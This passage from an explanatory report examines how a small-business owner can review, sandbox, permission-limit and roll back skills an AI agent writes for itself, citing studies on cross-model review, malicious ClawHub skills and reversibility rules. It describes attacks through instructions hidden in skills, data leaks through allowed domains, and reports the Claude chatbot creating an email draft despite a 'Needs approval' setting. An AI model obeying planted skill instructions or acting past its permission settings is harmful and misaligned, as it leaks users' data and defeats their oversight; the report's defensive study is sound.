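In a test closer to code review, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 (*When Does a Second Model Help?*). Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. The comparison is also tentative because Song has no raw output from the same-model reviews.

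Model strength clearly mattered in another experiment. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review and correct them without running the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed | GPT-5.5 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
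| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired three of its own programs and broke three others, for no net gain. GPT-5.5 improved its own work, so a model's review of its own code can help. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. A different model is therefore a good choice only if it is also capable, and letting it report problems is safer than letting it rewrite a working script.

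In the data from Zhong and colleagues, the same agent wrote and reviewed the code in 94% of the conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code. OpenClaw does something similar when it shortens an oversized skill. A separate call to the agent's main model compares the old and new instructions rule by rule, and if problems remain after one attempt at repair, OpenClaw leaves the skill unchanged. An ordinary program also checks the links and copies the moved sections word for word. These steps don't depend on the model's judgment, so they can't share its mistakes.

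A fresh copy of the agent's model could easily misread "this week's invoices" in the same way and approve the script, but the owner's three bills would still expose the mistake. A second check is most useful when it relies on a different kind of evidence, so her bills are probably a better check for this mistake than another model.

### Asking an expert

A human expert reviews the same material as an AI reviewer, but can also ask the owner what she meant. The expert gives a decision, and often a corrected version or an explanation.

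Some companies already review their agents' skills this way. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes the process at Warp, which makes software for programmers. One agent labels incoming problem reports, and people comment on its mistakes. A second agent regularly collects these comments and proposes a small edit to the first agent's skill, with a description of the feedback that prompted it. The first agent uses the edit only after an engineer has reviewed and approved it. In one case, a project member pointed out a missing label, and the second agent proposed a rule for when to apply it.

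This process is sound, and the decision comes before the change takes effect. But Segner's article, which Anthropic published, gives no figures on how many bad edits the engineers catch. The engineers also have advantages over the shop owner's hypothetical expert, because they know the project, review small edits and work at the company that depends on the result.

The owner would have to pay somebody or ask a favor, so she should make the review easy. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, programmers were more willing to review AI-written changes that had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. She could supply most of this without reading code, by sending her original request, the three bills with the correct total, and a list of the accounts the script uses.

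An expert's approval covers only the version the expert read. Under OpenClaw's default settings, the agent could revise the skill the next day. The owner would need to turn off automatic learning or send the expert every later change, and most small businesses won't do that for every script. Doing so makes more sense for the few scripts that handle money, mail or customers' details.

### Shared skills and private ones

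Normally, only the owner and her agent will see the invoice script. A shared skill can have thousands of users, and if one of them finds a security hole, the skill's author can fix it for everyone. This is the best argument for using a popular skill instead of having an agent write one.

Few people may have read a skill, even if many could inspect it. Yang, He and Zhou examined 2,870 changes to instruction files in popular public projects and found that 71.9% received no comment evaluating the instructions. They had already excluded changes on which nobody but the author had commented, so the share among all changes was probably higher.

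Strangers can also publish skills to attack the people who install them. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 apparently belonged to a single campaign (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share had fallen from about 12% to 8%, which is still very high.

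Other counts of malicious skills differ widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites at least 1,184 from twelve accounts by 5 February. In *Technical Report* (2026), a separate study of ClawHub, researchers confirmed 76 by hand but didn't have time to check every skill their scanner had flagged. In data from Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's automatic review had labelled 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) malicious by 31 May. Some of the difference comes from timing, removals and duplicates. When Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from a set of 703 malicious skills found in public collections, only 193 remained, and they could confirm malicious intent in 148 of those.

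The owner can't rely on popularity to avoid these skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings, and that anyone with a week-old account could publish a skill. A skill the agent writes itself avoids the risk of a malicious author, but *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, warns that the agent could use a malicious shared skill as a template.

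For the invoice summary, a skill from a known publisher with a record of fixing faults would probably be safer than one the agent wrote itself. A skill from an unknown author would probably be worse than the agent's, because its faults might be deliberate.

### What is left for the user

The owner still has to choose the reviewer, and she can get that wrong too. Koi's February update lists fake security-scanning skills among the malicious ones on ClawHub, so she shouldn't install the first scanner she finds there. A strong model from a different company than the one behind her agent is a reasonable choice and costs only a few cents per review.

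She can also test the reviewer without understanding code. Her dry runs left her with three versions of the script that she knows are wrong. She can give the reviewer those versions, along with her original request, and count how many it rejects. She should include the corrected version too, because a reviewer that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. This test won't show whether the reviewer can find security holes, but a reviewer that misses faults she already knows about isn't worth keeping.

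The reviewer will sometimes be unsure and need a decision from the owner. Yang, He and Zhou suggest that an AI reviewer should handle simple defects itself, and gather the relevant background on harder questions before passing them to a person. Whether this works for her depends on how the reviewer words the question.

ClawHub's *Self Improving Agent 3.0.0* (2026), a report on a skill that saves an agent's errors and lessons for later sessions, contains both good and bad wording. ClawHub rated the skill "Review" based on its files, without running it. In one finding, ClawHub explains that a mistaken or sensitive lesson could affect later sessions, and recommends that the owner approve important lessons before the agent adds them to its standing instructions. The owner could understand and act on that. In another, ClawHub advises her to inspect the scripts before turning on an optional feature,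 which is the task she needed a reviewer for.

A reviewer should ask her only about things she knows. It could ask, "This script sends a copy of every summary to an address you have never written to. Did you ask for that?" If it asked, "Line 112 doesn't check the path of the attachment. Continue?", she wouldn't know the answer and would probably say yes because she wants her summary. If the reviewer can't phrase a concern as a question about her shop, it should refuse the change or send it to an expert.

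## Limiting what new code can do and undoing it

The shop owner can't tell whether her 180-line script is correct, and even a good reviewer will miss some faults. But she can decide how much a faulty script could do. She can answer "May it read your mail and send messages?" without being a programmer, because she knows what is in her mail and who should see her accounts.

Her answer matters only if the computer enforces it. If the agent merely describes the script's permissions and leaves one out, the script still uses that access. Enforcing the list makes the script fail as soon as it tries something that isn't on it.

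### What current limits enforce

A sandbox is an environment that limits the files, network addresses and accounts a program can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes one for the commands Claude Code runs. If a script tries to reach a new internet domain, the sandbox blocks the connection, and the user can refuse it, allow it once or allow it permanently. The code editor Zed has a similar sandbox for its agent. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes OpenClaw's sandbox and its separate "tool policy".

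| Limit | What it enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Commands, and any programs they start, can write only in the project folder and reach only approved domains | Commands can read most of the computer by default; the agent's built-in file tools and its control of the screen are outside the sandbox |
| Zed's sandbox | File writes and network access by the agent's commands, and which sites its web tool can reach | Extensions and outside agents; protection is weaker in some conditions on Windows |
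| OpenClaw's sandbox | Tools run in an enclosed environment with no access, read-only access or full access to the agent's working folder | It is optional, and without it tools run directly on the computer |
| OpenClaw's tool policy | Which tools the agent can call, by name | What a command does once it runs |

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls the project's sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. This weakness matters more to beginners, because a programmer would probably install the component, while the shop owner might dismiss the warning like any other notification.

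Claude Code and OpenClaw set these limits for a project or an agent, not for a single skill. Allowing an invoice script to use the mail service therefore also allows a script that renames photographs to use it. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that gives each skill its own list of permissions and checks every action against it. The user can approve a sensitive action once, approve it for the session or refuse it. In tests with harmful instructions hidden in skills, the prototype cut the success rate from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious attacks and from 35.3% to 20.7% for attacks that blended into their surroundings. It used about 25% more tokens, the units of text that users pay for.

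That reduction is useful, but nearly one attack in five still succeeded. The check also relies partly on a model to work out what access each command needs before it runs. Jha and colleagues found that most defenses for coding agents rely on a model's judgment, and they list enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the open research problems.

### Controls that only seem to work

A skill's written description doesn't enforce any limits on what the skill does, and it often leaves out what a user would need to know. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) searched 878 cybersecurity skills for wording about four things: what the skill works from, what it produces, its limits, and an example. About half mentioned limits and 19% gave an example, but only 2.3% had all four. These figures are approximate because the search relied on keywords that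 nobody had checked by hand.

Permission settings can also mislead users. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. They concluded that a model sometimes approves such actions without the user seeing it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but old ones kept it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings.

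These products may have changed since June. The owner can test a setting by choosing "ask me first" and requesting something harmless that should trigger a question. Research prototypes are not much better at letting users take access back. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

### The cost of narrow limits

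Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because "each new capability needs configuring". If one of the owner's suppliers starts posting bills on a website, she has to allow that site. If the script needs to write in a second folder, somebody has to edit a settings file. She would probably ask her agent to make that edit, and the agent would then be setting its own limits. Anthropic's auto mode has a rule against that.

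In OpenClaw, sandboxed sessions don't get the tool that writes and changes learned skills, so an owner who runs all her agent's work in the sandbox also stops it from learning.

Granting an agent broad permissions removes the interruptions but also most of the protection. An agent allowed to run any Python script can do anything a Python script can do, so Claude Code drops such rules when a user switches to auto mode. In OpenClaw, taking away the agent's tool for writing files achieves little if it can still run commands, because a command can write files too. Even access to a single domain can be too broad. Anthropic warns that code allowed to reach github.com, where anyone can store files, may be able to leak data through it.

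### An access list for the invoice script

The owner can write down what the script needs without reading any of it, and compare that with what the agent requested.

| | What the script needs | What the agent requested |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read messages from suppliers | Read, delete and send any message |
| Files | Save attachments in the invoice folder and edit one spreadsheet | Write anywhere in her documents |
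| Messages | Send the totals to her | Send to anyone |
| Internet | The mail and messaging services | Any site |

Each row of the last column goes beyond what the job requires, and she can see this by knowing what the job is.

A sandbox like Claude Code's could enforce the rows on files and internet access but not the one on mail. It would have to allow the mail service's domain, and because it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, it couldn't distinguish reading a bill from deleting it or forwarding it to a stranger. That limit has to be set in the mail account, for example through a login that can read mail but not send it. If her mail service doesn't offer one, she could have suppliers' bills forwarded to a separate mailbox and give the script access only to that. A planted instruction could then leak her bills but not her other mail.

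### A notice when access grows

Once the owner has approved a list of what the code can access, she needs a notice only when a new version requests access that isn't on the list. The notice should show the additional access requested.

*AC4A* (2026) comes close to this. A user types something like "grant access to calendar for July", a model turns it into a formal permission, and the user checks it. When the system blocks an action, it shows only the access that is still missing. But its permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't always remove the access it granted.

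This kind of notice would help with the three harmless-looking changes that together sent the shop's accounts to a stranger. The first change only saved copies of the summary, so she would get no notice if the copies stayed in the invoice folder. The second would trigger a notice that the skill needs permission to send email, and the third would trigger one naming the new recipient. But if she had agreed at the start to let the skill email anyone, she would have seen neither notice.

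The notice can't reveal misuse of access the owner has already granted. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. For example, she might let the skill send her accountant the December figures, and the agent might then use that access to send him every week's figures.

Her approval also has to apply to particular code, not just to the skill's name. Otherwise the agent can replace the script and keep the permission. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes checking, when a skill is used, that its code and everything it depends on are still what the user approved. This would catch a component that changed after approval, but not one that was malicious from the start.

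### How well people judge access requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest user study. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

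The participants who approved or refused each action were judging consequences instead of code. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions (the detection rate) and refused about 6% of the necessary ones (the false alarm rate). If 5% of all actions were excessive, about 2.2% of the actions they approved would be excessive. Anthropic's professional testers caught a far smaller share of dangerous commands, but the studies can't be compared directly because excessive actions were far more common in Yan's study and the sessions were short. The result still suggests that people without programming skills can give useful answers when asked about an action's consequences.

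Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The group blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered.

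Some approvals may have been sensible, because a participant might have wanted the lounge pass. Yan also assigned late recruits only to the group that set rules, so assignment was not fully random. Still, the owner should probably choose "never" for anything that none of her skills will need, instead of leaving the decision for later.

People find it harder to judge what an agent needs than what it will do. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide which data an assistant could share. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it was unneeded. This is a good reason for the owner to list what the agent needs before she sees the agent's own list.

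Neither study involved an agent that writes and keeps its own code. There appear to be no user studies of access summaries for self-extending agents, so nobody knows how well people like the shop owner would judge a notice about a new version of a skill.

### Restoring an earlier version

Access limits can't keep a script from doing its permitted work badly. For that, the owner needs rollback, which means restoring the version that was in use before a change. Suppose the agent has misunderstood her complaint about credit notes and made the skill worse. In OpenClaw, the process works like this:

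1. Before the agent changes the skill, OpenClaw saves a full copy of it.
2. OpenClaw checks the new files and puts them in place. It also records who made the change, when and why, in a list that keeps the latest 500 entries.
3. The owner sees the "Learned" row in the browser, or notices that the next summary is wrong.
4. She presses Undo or tells the agent "undo", which works in a chat service even if she has never turned on notices there.
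5. OpenClaw saves the current version as well, then restores the older one. She can therefore reverse the undo.

She can also restore an older version from the skill's history, but OpenClaw keeps only the ten newest saved versions of each skill, and every change, including an undo, adds one. If an agent patched the invoice skill eleven times in an afternoon, the history would no longer include the version that worked that morning. She should keep her own copy of any version that has passed her test on the three bills.

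A new skill has no earlier version to restore, so a user can only archive it, which hides it from the agent. Upgrades can also make earlier versions harder to recover. OpenClaw no longer reads the backups that an earlier release made during its weekly reviews, so users who need those files have to copy them by hand.

### Testing a copy before switching

The agent can also make its changes in a copy and leave the working version alone until the copy has passed a test. In *Self-Forking Agents*, Eidhof describes building such an agent on top of Pi. When he asks it through Telegram for an improvement, the agent creates a separate working copy of its code, makes the changes there, checks them and opens a pull request. The running agent stays as it was until the change is accepted.

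This lets Eidhof, a programmer, decide on changes before they take effect. The shop owner would receive a pull request full of code, which is of little use to her.

The idea would suit her better if the new version ran beside the old one for a week. Both would read the same bills, but only the old one could change her spreadsheet or send messages. She would see both totals and a list of the bills the two versions treated differently. The trial needs the access limits too, because a test copy with a full mail login can do as much damage as the real script.

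### When undo can replace review

Undoing a change can replace reviewing it in advance if the owner notices the harm, the old version still exists and the effect is reversible. OpenClaw's saved versions mainly help with the second condition, because they restore the skill but don't reverse what it did. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents in general: an agent can always discard what is in its working memory, but it can only partly reverse its effects on the world.

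*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. If a summary leaks, the last requirement is not met, even if every file on the user's computer returns to normal.

Restoring a file can also destroy later work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and then somebody else edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. If the script enters wrong amounts on Monday and the owner adds payment notes on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's spreadsheet would erase her notes along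 with the wrong amounts.

The five possible faults in the invoice script have very different outcomes. The table assumes that the computer and the mail account enforce her narrow list.

| Fault | Do the limits contain it? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood request | No, because the wrong total needs the same access as the right one | The script and spreadsheet, yes; a late payment, no |
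| Ordinary bug | No | The script and spreadsheet, yes; a wrong payment, only with the supplier's help |
| Security hole | Mostly, because a hostile attachment can overwrite files only in the invoice folder | Yes, if she has a copy of that folder |
| Too much access | Yes, because the extra access is gone | Not needed; without the limits, sent mail and permanently deleted mail would be lost |
| Planted instruction | Yes, because the script can send only to her | Not needed; without the limits, she could stop future copies but not recall old ones |

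The limits work best against security holes, excess access and planted instructions, which she would have trouble finding by reading an explanation or checking totals. They don't stop her from acting on a wrong total, and the effects of doing so may be impossible to contain or undo, but she has a fair chance of catching the error with her three bills. To guard against the security hole, the skill's own files must also be outside the folder where the script saves attachments, or a hostile attachment could replace the script.

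### When to interrupt the user

Waghmare and Sufi sort an agent's actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom the agent should have in each. The examples here are from the shop.

| Class | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act | Read a bill |
| Restorable | Act, then tell the user | Edit a spreadsheet that has a saved copy |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Place an order she can cancel for a fixed fee |
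| Hard to recover | Ask every time | Pay the wrong supplier |
| Irreversible | Never act alone | Send the accounts to a stranger |

Reversibility alone would be too strict a test for her. A weekly summary to her accountant is irreversible, so she would have to approve it 52 times a year, and she would soon stop reading the question. Growth in access alone would be too lenient, because a script that may pay suppliers never needs more access to pay the wrong one. A better rule combines the two:

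- If a change needs no new access, the agent applies it, saves the old version and mentions it in the next weekly summary.
- If a change needs new access but she could undo the effects herself, the agent applies it and sends her a separate notice with an Undo button.
- If the new access could cause something she can't undo, such as sending data to a new recipient, the agent asks first. No answer means no.
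- Payments and permanent deletions need her approval every time, because each one is different.

New access to private information should be treated as irreversible if the skill can send anything to anyone but the user. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar safeguard on 2,158 recorded agent runs. Once the agent had read data, it needed approval to send anything to a destination that wasn't on an approved list. The safeguard would have paused all 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the safeguard produced only nine more prompts than the simpler rule, but still averaged about 1.6 per run. The approved list was empty in this test, so the result doesn't show how many prompts a good list would prevent. The safeguard would have paused the 11 extra attacks only because it counted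 visits to web pages as possible leaks.

In the busy week with three new scripts and six revisions, the owner would get at most three questions about the new scripts, and none about the revisions unless a revision would give a script risky new access. Each question should include what she could do if something went wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out recovery steps before an action, so that the user can inspect them before approving the action. For the invoice script, the steps might be "Restore yesterday's spreadsheet. Messages already sent can't be recalled."

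The rule depends on somebody classifying actions correctly, which is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. When an action's class is unclear, the agent should therefore treat it as irreversible.

The first part of the rule also needs a safeguard, because a revision with no new access can still make the totals wrong. The agent should interrupt her if rerunning her three bills gives a different result.

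OpenClaw's learning settings don't make these distinctions. Each mode, "auto" or "propose", handles every background change the same way, whether the change rewords a sentence or adds a recipient.
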